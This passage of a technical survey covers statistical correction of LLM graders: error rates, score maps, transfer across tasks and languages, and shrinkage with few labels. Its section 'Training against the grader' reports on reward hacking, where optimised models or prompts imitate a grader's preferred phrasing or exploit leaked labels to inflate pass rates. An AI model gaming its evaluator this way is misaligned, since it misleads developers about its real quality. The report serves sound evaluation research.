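In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore tried to predict a new model's score using several graders and human labels for several older models. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then graded all the feedback as valid or invalid, and humans labelled the feedback from six of the models.

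Most of the graders recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A grader with Se = 0.96 and Sp = 0.25 has a J of 0.21, so a correction based on that grader alone multiplies sampling errors by almost five.

Jain and colleagues instead fitted all the graders together. They assumed that each grader has the same Se and Sp for every graded model, and predicted each raw pass rate with the usual formula. They estimated 14 true pass rates and 28 error rates from 196 raw pass rates. The fit looks for the values that best reproduce the raw rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. The penalty is heaviest for Sp, where the graders were weakest.

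The labels are necessary because many combinations of true pass rates and grader error rates fit the raw pass rates equally well. Suppose a grader passes 42% of one model's outputs and 60% of another's. The true rates could be 20% and 50%, with Se at 0.9 and Sp at 0.7, or 30% and 60%, with Se at 0.84 and Sp at 0.76. Adding graders doesn't remove this ambiguity, because each one's error rates can shift in the same way.

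To test the method, Jain and colleagues hid the labels of some of the six models and predicted their scores. With no labelled models, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. With one, the method matched their best voting rule, which had a largest error of 2.8 points. That rule rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 graders did. With five labelled models, the method's error was 1.2 points.

The improvement from one labelled model to five is probably smaller than it looks, because the figure for one labelled model is the largest of five errors, while the figure for five is the error on the one remaining model. The largest of five errors is typically about twice as big as a single error drawn from the same distribution. The six models were also similar, with five true rates between 92.8% and 95.4% and one of 86.5%. Without a grader, predicting each model's rate as the average of the other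 five would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression did better, but testing it on six similar models doesn't show how it would handle an unusually good or bad one.

It also needed a lot of human labelling, about 870 to 1,230 pieces of feedback per model. Labelling feedback from the five models that Jain and colleagues added to an existing dataset took about 200 person-hours. That much labelling makes sense for a developer who will score many later models on the same task. Jain and colleagues call constant error rates a strong assumption and note that a grader's ability to catch a mistake may depend on which model made it. Pooling graders also can't remove errors they share, and all 14 missed the same quarter or so of the invalid feedback.

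### Training against the grader

A new model may differ from the old one by chance in ways that affect the grader. When a developer trains a model to raise the grader's score, these differences become systematic, because training favours whatever the grader overrates.

Selection alone can produce the effect. Suppose half of a system's answers to every prompt are good, and the developer generates answers until the example grader passes one. Users then see only passed answers, 75% of which are good. Se is 1 and Sp is 0 among these answers because the grader passed all of them. The raw pass rate is 100%, and Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives an impossible 117%. The score map correctly gives 75%, because choosing answers by their mark doesn't change the chance that a passed answer is good.

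Training can also make the score map inaccurate, because the model learns to write answers it didn't write before. If it picks up phrases and formats that the grader rewards, the share of good answers among the passes might fall to 60%. The raw rate would still be 100% and the map would still give 75%, so only new human labels could reveal the decline.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how, as a model trains on a learned score, the score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Retraining the grader on new human feedback slows this process, but each round helps less than the one before.

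Changing only the prompt can be enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems in which a program repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise a grader's score. Some of the results imitated the grader's phrasing, and in other cases the correct labels leaked to the program. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites one of Wahi's results, from a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases, in which exploiting the evaluation gave a pass rate of 100%, compared with 68.1% for a clean baseline. Because Wahi's cases include leaked labels, this gap can't be attributed to the grader's preferences alone.

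After training against a grader, a developer therefore needs labels on a fresh random sample of the model's outputs. Measuring with a grader not used in the training also helps, but less so if graders reward the same surface features, as Song and colleagues found.

### Replacing the grader

The grader also changes when its developer releases a new version or withdraws the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared successive versions of graders from three model families on the same set of proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. The study did not find that newer versions are generally stricter, so a developer can't predict the direction of the change.

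No score map can separate proposals that have the same score. If half of the proposals were good, a grader that gave 93% of them one score could save less than 8% of the human labels, even if it judged the remaining 7% perfectly.

A developer who notices a less extreme change can easily correct for it. Suppose the example grader's new version has Se = 0.8 and Sp = 0.9. On a batch with 50% good outputs, it passes 45%, compared with 60% before. Correcting the 45% with the old error rates gives (0.45 − 0.3)/0.6 = 25%, and using the old average residual gives 35%. Using the new error rates gives the true share, (0.45 − 0.1)/0.7 = 50%.

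A developer can measure a new grader's error rates without new human labeling. The existing labels describe the outputs and don't depend on the grader, so the developer can run the new grader on the trusted set and recompute Se and Sp, the average residual or the score map. Fiedler notes that this works for both Rogan–Gladen and PPI++. The developer must have kept the full outputs and prompts as well as the labels. The same method works when the grader's instructions change. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell a change in the grader from a change in the system, simulates grader changes both by using a smaller model and by prompting the same model to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt.

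Old labels remain useful only while the labelled outputs are representative of those the grader now marks. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a loss of agreement with humans that can occur when the cases change but the grader doesn't. In its experiments, repeatedly revising the grader's prompt could restore performance after such a change, though the benefit depended on the revision method and timing. Each revision creates a new grader, so the developer has to run the new grader on the trusted set, using labels that played no part in the revision.

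If the graded model and the grader change in the same week, either change could cause a fall in the raw pass rate. Running the new grader on the old model's labelled outputs isolates the effect of changing the grader, because those outputs haven't changed. Measuring the new grader's error rates on the new model's answers still requires labels on those answers.

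## Carrying a correction to another task or domain

Moving a grader from marking mathematics to marking summaries changes the questions, the kinds of mistake and what counts as a pass. Theory can't predict how much of a correction will still work after such a move, so the evidence has to come from trials, of which Afrin and Shihab ran 1,176.

### How the transfers worked

The trials covered eight domains:

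- school mathematics
- multiple-choice knowledge questions
- questions about a passage
- two kinds of yes-or-no question
- dialogue summaries
- short programs
- questions that invite common misconceptions

Each domain had 40 questions. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered them, and an automatic rule checked whether each answer was correct, for example by comparing the final number or running unit tests. The grader received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returned a score between 0 and 1.

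Eight domains give 8 × 7 = 56 pairs of source and target, so the eight graders of 1 to 7 billion parameters give 448 combinations of grader, source and target. Four graders of 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. Repeating the main experiment with answers from a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B, adds 448.

Afrin and Shihab split each domain's 40 items into 24 and 16. They fitted score maps on the source domain's 24 items and tested them on the target domain's 24. They used the target's other 16 items as a small trusted set, to compare maps learned there with maps learned elsewhere. For each map, they compared the Brier score before and after applying it. The *harm rate* is the share of transfers in which the map made the score worse.

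The table gives the average change in Brier score and the harm rate for the eight main graders. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement.

| Map | Labels | Change | Harm rate | Change, second generator | Harm rate, second generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from source | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
| Platt | 24 from source | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Isotonic | 24 from source | −0.078 | 33% | −0.113 | 22% |
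| Platt, reweighted | 24 from source | −0.052 | 34% | −0.067 | 23% |
| Platt, adjusted for label shift | 24 from source | +0.023 | 49% | +0.043 | 59% |
| Temperature, pooled | 168 from the seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
| Temperature | 16 from target | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |
| Platt | 16 from target | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |

Sixteen labels from the target did slightly better than 168 labels from other domains, but the average changes differ by only 0.008, and each is uncertain by about 0.08 either way. The difference between temperature and Platt scaling is much larger and appeared with both generators. The 95% interval for source-fitted Platt scaling runs from −0.149 to +0.005, so the main experiment doesn't establish that it helps on average.

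Temperature scaling from a single source lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.267, and the pooled temperature lowered it to 0.251. Neither score is better than the 0.25 that a grader would get by always answering 0.5. A developer with no labels could have matched the pooled temperature by choosing a very large T, which moves every score almost to 0.5 and keeps their order. The experiment shows that transferred temperatures removed much of the damage from overconfidence, but not that the resulting probabilities were informative.

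### Why one parameter travels better than two

If graders are overconfident in most domains, a temperature learned in one will usually help in another. But the shift in Platt scaling, b, fits the source domain's pass rate, which may be very different from the target's.

With 24 labels, the fit can be even worse. If nearly all the source answers are correct, or nearly all are wrong, the labels contain little information about how the score relates to correctness. The Platt map's slope was almost zero in 20% of the source fits. A map with no slope gives every item the source's pass rate, whatever the grader's score. If that rate is 90% but only 30% of the target's answers are correct, the Brier score is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57, well above the average for the raw scores. A temperature that removes all the grader's confidence gives every item 0.5 instead, so the Brier score is 0.25 whatever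 the target's pass rate.

The shift also changes decisions. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the expected loss from the decisions from 0.507 to 0.728. Temperature scaling would not have changed any of these decisions, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

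Transferred Platt scaling did worse still on the more capable graders:

| Graders | Raw Brier score | After Platt from source | After Platt from 16 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, 1–7 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four, 7–9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

For the four mid-sized graders, the transferred map increased the error in 55% of transfers. A better grader has less error to remove, but a map that carries the wrong pass rate into the target adds about as much error as it does for a weaker grader. The 16 target labels still helped these graders, so their scores needed correcting. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive rather than established because only one of the 13 graders was a frontier model.

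### The difference in accuracy as a warning

A developer might hope to predict which transfers will fail from the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the shares of correct answers in source and target. A large gap does put a lower limit on the error under one condition. If the map's average score equals the pass rate in the source, then

calibration error in the target ≥ accuracy gap − change in the average mapped score.

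Suppose half of the source's outputs are good, and a well-calibrated map gives 0.25 to half of all outputs and 0.75 to the other half. In each of two possible targets, 30% of the outputs are good, which is 20 points lower than in the source. In target A, the grader also gives lower scores, so the map gives 0.25 to 90% of outputs and 0.75 to 10%, for an average of 0.30. The map can still be exactly right there. In target B, the map's scores are still split evenly, but humans pass only 5% of the outputs that get 0.25 and 55% of those that get 0.75, so every score is 20 points too high.

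A gap of zero is no safer. The gap is also zero in the earlier example where the map fails because the relation between score and quality is reversed.

In the data, the gap only weakly predicted the change in Brier score after Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 with the second generator's answers. Afrin and Shihab also show that a study could easily overstate the correlation by computing the gap from the same labels it uses to measure the outcome. Doing so in their study would have given a correlation of 0.44.

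The grader's raw Brier score on the 16 labelled target items was a better predictor, and it worked with both generators. Where the raw scores were poor, the mapped scores tended to be poor too. However, both predictors require target labels, and the same 16 labels can be used to fit a temperature.

### A certificate that needs too many labels

Afrin and Shihab also turned the lower limit into a certificate of failure, a rule that rejects a transferred map only if its calibration error in the target exceeds a tolerance with 95% confidence. With n labelled items in each domain and six candidate maps, the allowance for sampling error on each estimated average is about 1.78/√n, and the rule subtracts six such allowances. With 16 items, they total 2.7, so the rule can never reject a map, because the difference between two shares cannot exceed 1.

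With 1,024 items in each domain, the six allowances add up to 0.33, or 33 points. At a tolerance of 10 points, the rule therefore rejects a map only if the remaining evidence exceeds 43 points. In simulated populations built from the real scores, the rule detected 13% of the maps with a true error above the tolerance when each domain had 1,024 items, 2% with 512, and none with 256 or fewer, so a map's escaping rejection is not meaningful evidence that its error is within the tolerance.

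Much of this weakness comes from comparing the target with the source. Once target items have labels, a developer can compare their pass rate directly with their average mapped score. The difference is the average residual, which the transport test uses. It also gives a lower limit on the calibration error, and at the same level of caution the developer would subtract only two allowances from it, a total of 0.11 with 1,024 items. The transport test uses an ordinary standard error, which is less cautious than these allowances, so it can detect a 10-point bias with about 100 labels.

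### Why reweighting had no effect

Importance weighting corrected a strong covariate shift in the controlled experiments described earlier, where source and target items covered the same range of scores. In transfers between real domains, it left Platt scaling's average Brier score unchanged at 0.362.

The classifier that set the weights used only the words of each question. Its median AUROC was 1.0, so it separated the domains almost perfectly, which is easy when questions in one domain ask for Python functions and those in the other ask for summaries of conversations. No source question resembled the target questions, so the classifier gave every source question a similar, very low probability of belonging to the target domain. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1 therefore made each one close to 1, and the weighting changed almost nothing. The effective sample size of the 24 source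 labels was 23.9.

An effective number of labels close to the actual number is usually a good sign, but here it occurred even though the source and target did not overlap at all. A developer who uses importance weighting should check how well the classifier separates source from target as well as the effective number. The items might overlap somewhat if they were described by something other than their words, such as the type of mistake, and Afrin and Shihab make no claim about other descriptions.

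The adjustment for label shift did the most harm. It assumes that the grader scores good and bad outputs as it did in the source domain. If the grader is simply harsher in the new domain, the adjustment treats this harshness as a lower pass rate and lowers the scores further. It reduced error under simulated label shift but did harm in about half of the transfers between real domains.

### What limits the evidence

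Each transfer is tested on only 24 items, so its result is noisy. The 1,176 transfers also reuse the same few graders and domains, so they provide much less evidence than 1,176 independent transfers would. The main experiment has only 64 combinations of grader and target. Afrin and Shihab account for this in their intervals, and they repeated the analysis with ten different splits of the items. Temperature scaling with target labels was best or tied for best in all ten.

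All the answers came from models with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, whose mistakes are likely to be more obvious than those of current systems. The graders also received at most 300 characters of each answer, although the unit tests ran on whole programs.

No humans labelled the data. For the 65% of summaries with borderline overlap with the reference, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same small model that wrote the answers, labelled them correct or incorrect. A fixed overlap threshold would have agreed with the final labels on only 32.5% of the summaries. Some of the error attributed to the graders in this domain may therefore be error in the labels. Human labels could make transfer harder, because different people usually mark different tasks and may not be equally strict.

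### A test with human ratings

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) ran a smaller test in *Human-Residual Steering*, with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader and human ratings on a five-point scale. They learned each correction on one of seven benchmarks and applied it to the other six. Four of the benchmarks were criteria for judging summaries, one was the overall quality of chat replies, and two were sets of ratings of assistants' answers.

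They tried a *Dirichlet map*, which takes the grader's probabilities for all five grades and returns five corrected ones. It has about 30 fitted parameters and can move probability from any grade to any other. They also tried a correction to the grader's internal state and *fine-tuning*, which retrains the grader itself. The table gives the ranked probability score, a version of the Brier score for ordered grades. Lower scores are better.

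| Correction | Learned on another benchmark | Learned on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Temperature | 0.825 | about 0.81 |
| Dirichlet map | 0.732 | 0.489 |
| Internal state | 0.850 | 0.473 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.786 | 0.450 |

The figure of 0.81 is the average of their separate results for the seven benchmarks.

Temperature scaling lost almost none of its benefit when transferred, but that benefit was small even with target labels. The Dirichlet map lost 40% of its benefit and was still the best transferred correction. This seems to conflict with Afrin and Shihab's result, where the map with more parameters transferred worse. Sample size is one likely reason, because these maps were fitted to far more than 24 items. The grader may also have made consistent errors in the grades it chose, which changing its confidence can't correct. Also, 12 of the 42 transfers were between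 criteria for the same collection of summaries, a much smaller change than from mathematics to summarisation.

Lyu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they agree with Afrin and Shihab about the value of target labels. They fitted a Dirichlet map on 100 target items for three benchmarks, and it scored within 0.011 of the same map fitted on the full training set, although they used further labelled items for validation.

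### New essay questions

Researchers in automated essay scoring have faced this problem for over a decade. A scorer trained on essays about one question, which the field calls a *prompt*, often does poorly on essays about another. *Activations as Features* (2025) describes essay scores as highly sensitive to the question and cites work from 2015 and 2016 that treated each question as a separate domain.

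One response is to rely on features that don't depend on the topic. *Towards Prompt Generalization* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave its scorer information about the grammatical errors in each essay. Scoring on unseen questions improved most for grammar and other qualities that have little to do with the question. This suggests that a correction to how a grader treats grammar or format will transfer better than a correction to how it treats content.

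Strict tests of scorers based on large language models are still uncommon, according to *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026). The paper discusses a study that trained models on 3,192 essays from the TOEFL English test and reported agreement of 0.81 with human scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The test essays answered the same eight questions as the training essays, so the figure does not measure agreement on new questions. A developer who reads that a grader or a correction "generalises" should check whether the test held out whole tasks or only individual answers.

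### New rubrics

A new rubric changes the human label even if the essay stays the same. In *When Rubrics Change*, Ashok Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) studied this with 500 school essays that humans had scored under six critical-thinking rubrics. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on some of the rubrics and tested it on the others, giving it the text of each new rubric.

| Grader | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
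|---|---|---|
| Trained on other essays and other rubrics | 40% | 0.353 |
| Also trained on the test essays' human scores under other rubrics | 47% | 0.431 |
| GPT-5-mini, no training | 49% | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, no training | 53% | 0.450 |

Human scores for the same essays under other rubrics helped, probably because a well-argued essay tends to do well on several criteria. Even so, the trained grader did no better overall than GPT-5, which was given only the new rubric. The experiment tested a fine-tuned grader rather than a score map, so it is only indirect evidence about corrections. A score map would have less information, because its only input is the grader's score, not the new rubric.

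### New texts and new raters

Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, found a correction that carries over to new translation systems but not to new texts or new raters. Their grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, marks the errors in a translation. The prompt for each translation included one rater's markings of other systems' translations of the same text. They measured how well the grader's markings matched that rater's, character by character, with an F1 score from 0 to 100.

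On data from a 2023 translation competition, the grader scored 51.6 on average, compared with 33.5 for XCOMET, the best existing tool for the task. The examples never came from the system under test, so the benefit carried over to new systems. But when the examples came from the same rater and a different text, the score fell to 27.1, below XCOMET's.

Changing the rater while keeping the text also removed most of the benefit. The score fell from 45.7 to 30.8 for English–German and from 57.5 to 38.8 for Chinese–English. Human raters agreed with one another only at about 35 to 39 on the same measure, so the examples had partly taught the grader one person's habits. A correction based on a single rater's trusted set can therefore fail when another rater supplies the labels, even on the same task.

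In Lail and Markham's grader prompt, examples from another category helped just as much as examples from the same category, but they only made the grader use its own scale more consistently. Human markings of a particular text contain much more specific information, most of which is irrelevant to a new text.

### New languages

A grader's ranking of outputs can carry over to a new language better than its scores do. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained graders in English, Spanish or Basque and tested them in all three. On Basque outputs, Latxa 3.1 8B, a model adapted to Basque, had nearly the same correlation with the reference scores whether it was trained in English (0.765) or Basque (0.761). But its mean squared error was higher with English training, at 1.138 compared with 1.010. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B did worse on both measures when trained only in English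 than when trained in Basque. Its correlation was 0.586 instead of 0.728, and its squared error was 1.818 instead of 1.246. For both models, training in several languages at once gave the lowest error on Basque.

In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026), six graders marked the results of 55 software tasks out of 100, with instructions in eight languages. GPT-4o's average mark was 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish, a change of about 47 points. Both graders marked the same outputs, so they would share the same human labels, and the difference between their average residuals would change by the same amount. At least one grader's average residual must therefore have changed by more than 23 points, and a mean-residual correction learned for that grader in English would be off by that much in Spanish.

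Before reusing a correction, a developer with two graders can compare their average marks on the source and target without any human labels. If the difference between the two graders' averages changes from source to target, at least one of the old average residuals is wrong for the target. A constant difference is weaker evidence that the residuals still hold, because both graders may have become harsher by the same amount.

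Mahmood and colleagues also propose a correction without labels. For each grader and language, they predict the average mark from the grader's overall average and the language's overall average, then subtract the difference between the actual and predicted averages from the marks. This makes the ranking of graders by average mark more consistent across languages. On tasks not used to calculate the correction, the average rank correlation between languages rose from 0.650 to 0.902. For a language left out of the calculation, the marks were not corrected, and the correlation rose only from 0.649 to 0.740.

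Mahmood and colleagues also compared a panel of five graders with human preferences in seven languages, because graders can be consistent across languages without being accurate. They report that agreement rose from 68.7% to 76.6%. The correction itself can't explain this gain, because the amounts it subtracts from the five graders' scores add up to zero in each language, which leaves the panel's average unchanged. The improvement must come from another step, possibly the treatment of ties, which they counted as disagreements.

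The method also can't detect an error that all the graders share. If every grader marks Swahili outputs five points too low, the differences between graders stay the same, and only human labels in Swahili would reveal the error. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, therefore includes a checklist item on whether humans evaluated at least part of the data in each language.

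## When the target has few trusted labels or none

A developer with 16 human labels on a new task can use them alone, reuse a correction from earlier tasks, or combine the two. In Afrin and Shihab's trials, a temperature fitted on 16 target labels did about as well as a temperature pooled from seven other domains, so discarding either would waste information.

### Weighing local labels against a borrowed correction

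Suppose a developer has measured a grader's average residual on several earlier tasks. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true average residual between tasks, σ² the variance of the residual on a single output, and m the number of labels on the new task. The local average residual has a sampling variance of σ²/m, and the average from earlier tasks typically misses the new task's value by τ. The most accurate combination gives the local estimate a weight of

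τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

and gives the rest to the earlier average. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls a noisy local estimate towards a common value.

For the example grader, σ² is 0.19, so 16 labels give σ²/m = 0.0119. If τ is 0.1, the local weight is 0.01/0.0219, or about 0.46. Suppose the earlier tasks had an average residual of −10 points. On the new task, the grader passes 60% of all outputs. Among the 16 labelled outputs, it wrongly passes five and wrongly fails one, so the local average residual is −4/16, or −25 points. The weighted average of the two residuals is −17 points, which gives a corrected pass rate of 43%. Using only the local labels would give 35%, and using only the borrowed correction would give 50%.

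The weight can also be written as m/(m + σ²/τ²), so the borrowed correction counts as σ²/τ² extra labels:

| τ | Worth of the borrowed correction, in labels | Local weight, 16 labels | Local weight, 50 labels | Local weight, 200 labels | Typical error with 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 76 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 4.5 points |
| 0.10 | 19 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 7.4 points |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 9.6 points |

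Without any borrowing, 16 labels give a typical error of 10.9 points.

A τ of 0.1 is not unusual. The average residual depends on the true pass rate, so the example grader's average residual varies across tasks even if Se and Sp stay the same. A standard deviation of 25 points in the tasks' true pass rates is enough to produce a τ of 0.1. If a grader's error rates vary less than its average residual, a developer can apply the same weighting to Se and Sp instead.

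The value of σ² should also come from earlier tasks. If a grader disagrees with humans on 10% of outputs, there is a 19% chance that 16 labels contain no disagreement. The variance estimated from those labels is then zero, so the formula gives the local labels all the weight.

Shrinkage lowers the average error over many tasks, but it can raise the error on an unusual one. If the new task's true residual is 20 points from the earlier average, a local weight of 0.46 leaves a bias of about 11 points. An interval based on the 7.4-point error is therefore valid only for tasks that resemble the earlier ones.

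### How much the residual varies between tasks

The observed average residuals vary between tasks because the true averages differ and because each is estimated from a limited number of labels. To estimate τ², a developer computes the variance of the observed averages and subtracts the part due to sampling, σ²/m. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) traces this subtraction to the James–Stein estimator of 1961, which shrinks several estimates together and can be more accurate than treating each one separately.

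With only a few earlier tasks, estimates of τ and of the weight on local labels are very uncertain. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the developer has five earlier tasks with 200 labels each. If the true residuals follow a bell curve, a typical 95% interval for τ runs from 0.05 to 0.30, which puts the weight on 16 local labels between 0.20 and 0.88. With 30 earlier tasks, the intervals narrow to between 0.08 and 0.14 for τ and between 0.34 and 0.61 for the weight. The average of five tasks is also uncertain by almost 5 points, which raises the best weight on the local labels from 0.46 to 0.51.

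A wrong weight does limited damage. If τ is 0.1, a weight of 0.20 gives a typical error of 8.3 points and a weight of 0.88 gives 9.7, both lower than the error from either source alone. Small trusted sets on the earlier tasks are a bigger problem. If each of the five tasks had only 16 labels, the subtraction would give zero or a negative number about 30% of the time. A developer who took that result literally would conclude that the residual never varies and ignore the new labels.

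A *hierarchical model* avoids such all-or-nothing results. It gives each task its own average residual, assumes that these averages come from a common distribution, and treats τ as unknown. The interval for a new task then reflects every plausible τ instead of a single estimate. The model needs a starting assumption about τ, which strongly affects the answer when there are only five tasks.

### Putting earlier knowledge into a prior

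Bayesian methods express earlier knowledge as a *prior*, a distribution of the values thought likely before the new labels arrive. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the mean-residual correction this way in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their method draws 10,000 plausible values of the average mark and 10,000 of the average residual, adds them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the sums as the interval. They chose priors that carry almost no information, and the intervals were virtually identical to the usual ones. The benefit was that the same procedure also works for other estimates, including some that suit graders with only a few possible marks.

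The same framework can include labels from earlier tasks. Suppose 75% of the grader's passes were good on earlier tasks, and the developer counts this as 20 labels, 15 good and 5 bad. If humans then find that 5 of 10 passes on the new task are good, the estimated share of good passes on that task is (15 + 5)/(20 + 10), or 67%. Choosing how many labels the earlier results count as is the same decision as choosing τ.

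*FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) uses an informative prior that the average residual is probably close to zero. It keeps the usual large-sample guarantee that the interval contains the truth at the stated rate, even if the prior is wrong. Among intervals with this guarantee, it chooses the one that is shortest on average if the prior is right. The interval is shorter than the standard one when the measured residual is near zero and longer when the residual is moderately large.

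With a bell-shaped prior on the grader's bias, the interval keeps growing as the bias grows. Cortinovis and Caron therefore recommend the *horseshoe* prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails that allow for an occasional large bias. With this prior, the interval returns to the standard one when the bias is large.

The bell-shaped version also has a flaw, because it halves the correction however many labels there are. Cortinovis and Caron set the prior's standard deviation equal to the standard error of the measured residual, so τ² equals σ²/m in the shrinkage formula and the weight is always one half. For the example grader, with its residual of −10 points, the correction would still be −5 points with many labels, giving a pass rate of 55% instead of 50%. They suggest that a fixed prior width may remove the problem.

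In their tests on protein structures, galaxy images and deforestation, both priors gave smaller errors and shorter intervals than PPI++. On gene data with heavily biased predictions, the horseshoe version matched the standard method, while the bell-shaped version did much worse. For one quantity estimated from census data, both did worse than the standard method when labels were few, which is when a developer would most need a prior. None of these predictions came from AI graders. For a grader known to err in one direction, a prior centred on the average residual from earlier tasks would make more sense than one centred on zero.

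### Many tasks at once

A developer with a few labels on each of many tasks can use those tasks to estimate how much to shrink. Li and Ignatiadis first apply PPI++ to each task separately. They then pull each PPI++ estimate towards the raw average of the predictions for that task, giving the estimate a weight of ω/(ω + its variance) and the raw average the remaining weight. The number ω is the same for every task and takes the place of τ². They choose ω by minimising an estimate of the total squared error, which they can compute without knowing the true averages.

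They tested the method on Amazon reviews, with labels on 20% of the data for each task. The predictions came from BERT, an older language model, with and without tuning for the job. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000:

| Method | Untuned model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Predictions alone | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| PPI++, pulled towards the average of all tasks | 9.3 | 6.3 |
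| PPI++, pulled towards each task's own predictions | 8.5 | 3.3 |

With the tuned model, PPI++ did worse than the uncorrected predictions. Its correction was unbiased, but with so few labels, the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. Li and Ignatiadis's method adapted to both cases. It beat the labels alone on 71% of tasks with the untuned model and 81% with the tuned one, but made the estimate worse on the rest.

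As the number of tasks grows, the method's average squared error is provably no higher than that of PPI++ or of the raw predictions. The simulations used 200 tasks, so a developer with eight can't rely on this result. The method also pulls each estimate towards an uncorrected average. If a grader scores every task 10 points too high, 16 labels per task would leave about half of that error. Pulling towards the average residual of the other tasks instead would remove nearly all of it.

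### Ranking search results with 30 or 100 labelled queries

In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) applied PPI++ to an Amazon search engine that had no dedicated human labellers. They wanted to estimate Precision@4, the share of a query's top four results that are relevant. PPI++ needs one predicted value per query, but their grader returned a probability of relevance for each result. They therefore listed all 16 patterns of relevant and irrelevant results and averaged their precisions, weighting each by the pattern's probability. For Precision@4, averaging the four probabilities gives the same number, so listing the patterns is only needed for measures that can't be calculated by adding up a value for each result.

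On a public set of shopping queries, 30 labelled queries gave a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding marks from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 other queries cut it to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would give alone. But Divekar and Majumder's separate comparison of sample sizes lists 4.45 for the same grader and 60,000 queries, which would mean no gain. It lists 3.45 for 300 unlabelled queries and 3.67 for 3,000. Divekar and Majumder conclude that 3,000 are enough. The theory in earlier sections also predicts little benefit from adding more, though the rise in standard error with more data suggests noise in the experiment.

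They then used the method to choose between two ways of rewriting customers' queries, many of which mixed Hindi and English. Domain experts labelled 100 queries in two hours, and the grader marked 8,400 more. Both versions appeared to improve on the existing search. In a later live trial, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.1% and version 2 by 1.7%.

Divekar and Majumder state that their estimates correctly predicted that version 1 would win, but their figures support this in only three of six comparisons. The table shows the estimated precision of version 1 minus that of version 2, in points. A partly relevant product counts as irrelevant under the strict standard and relevant under the loose one.

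| Standard | Results counted | Human labels alone | With the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Strict | 2 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Strict | 4 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| Loose | 1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Loose | 2 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Loose | 4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Version 1 scored higher every time on the 100 human labels alone. All of these differences are small for 100 queries, so neither column is strong evidence, but nothing here suggests that the grader helped to pick the winner. The case does show why the human standard matters, because the correction lowered the grader's average score for the existing search from 74.9% to 55.3% under the strict standard and raised it from 74.9% to 89.5% under the loose one.

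### Reporting a range when there are no labels

Without target labels, every correction depends on an assumption that the target data can't confirm, as the impossibility proof showed. A developer can instead assume bounds on Se and Sp and report the range of pass rates that follows. Suppose the grader passes 60% of a new batch, Se is 0.9, and Sp is known only to lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives

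- (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.40 for the lowest Sp
- (0.6 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.57 for the highest.

The true pass rate therefore lies between 40% and 57%. If Se is also uncertain, the lowest estimate uses the highest Se and the lowest Sp, and the highest estimate uses the lowest Se and the highest Sp. With Se between 0.85 and 0.95, the range becomes 36% to 62%.

Sampling error widens the range further. With 1,000 marks and Se fixed at 0.9, adding a 95% margin at each end gives 34% to 61%. If the developer only needs to know whether at least 30% of the outputs are good, this range is still enough, because all of it is above 30%.

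The raw pass rate sometimes rules out part of the assumed range. If the grader passes 25% of a batch, Sp must be at least 0.75, because a lower value would put the pass rate above 25% even if every output were bad. Over the rest of the assumed range, the true pass rate is between 0% and 7%.

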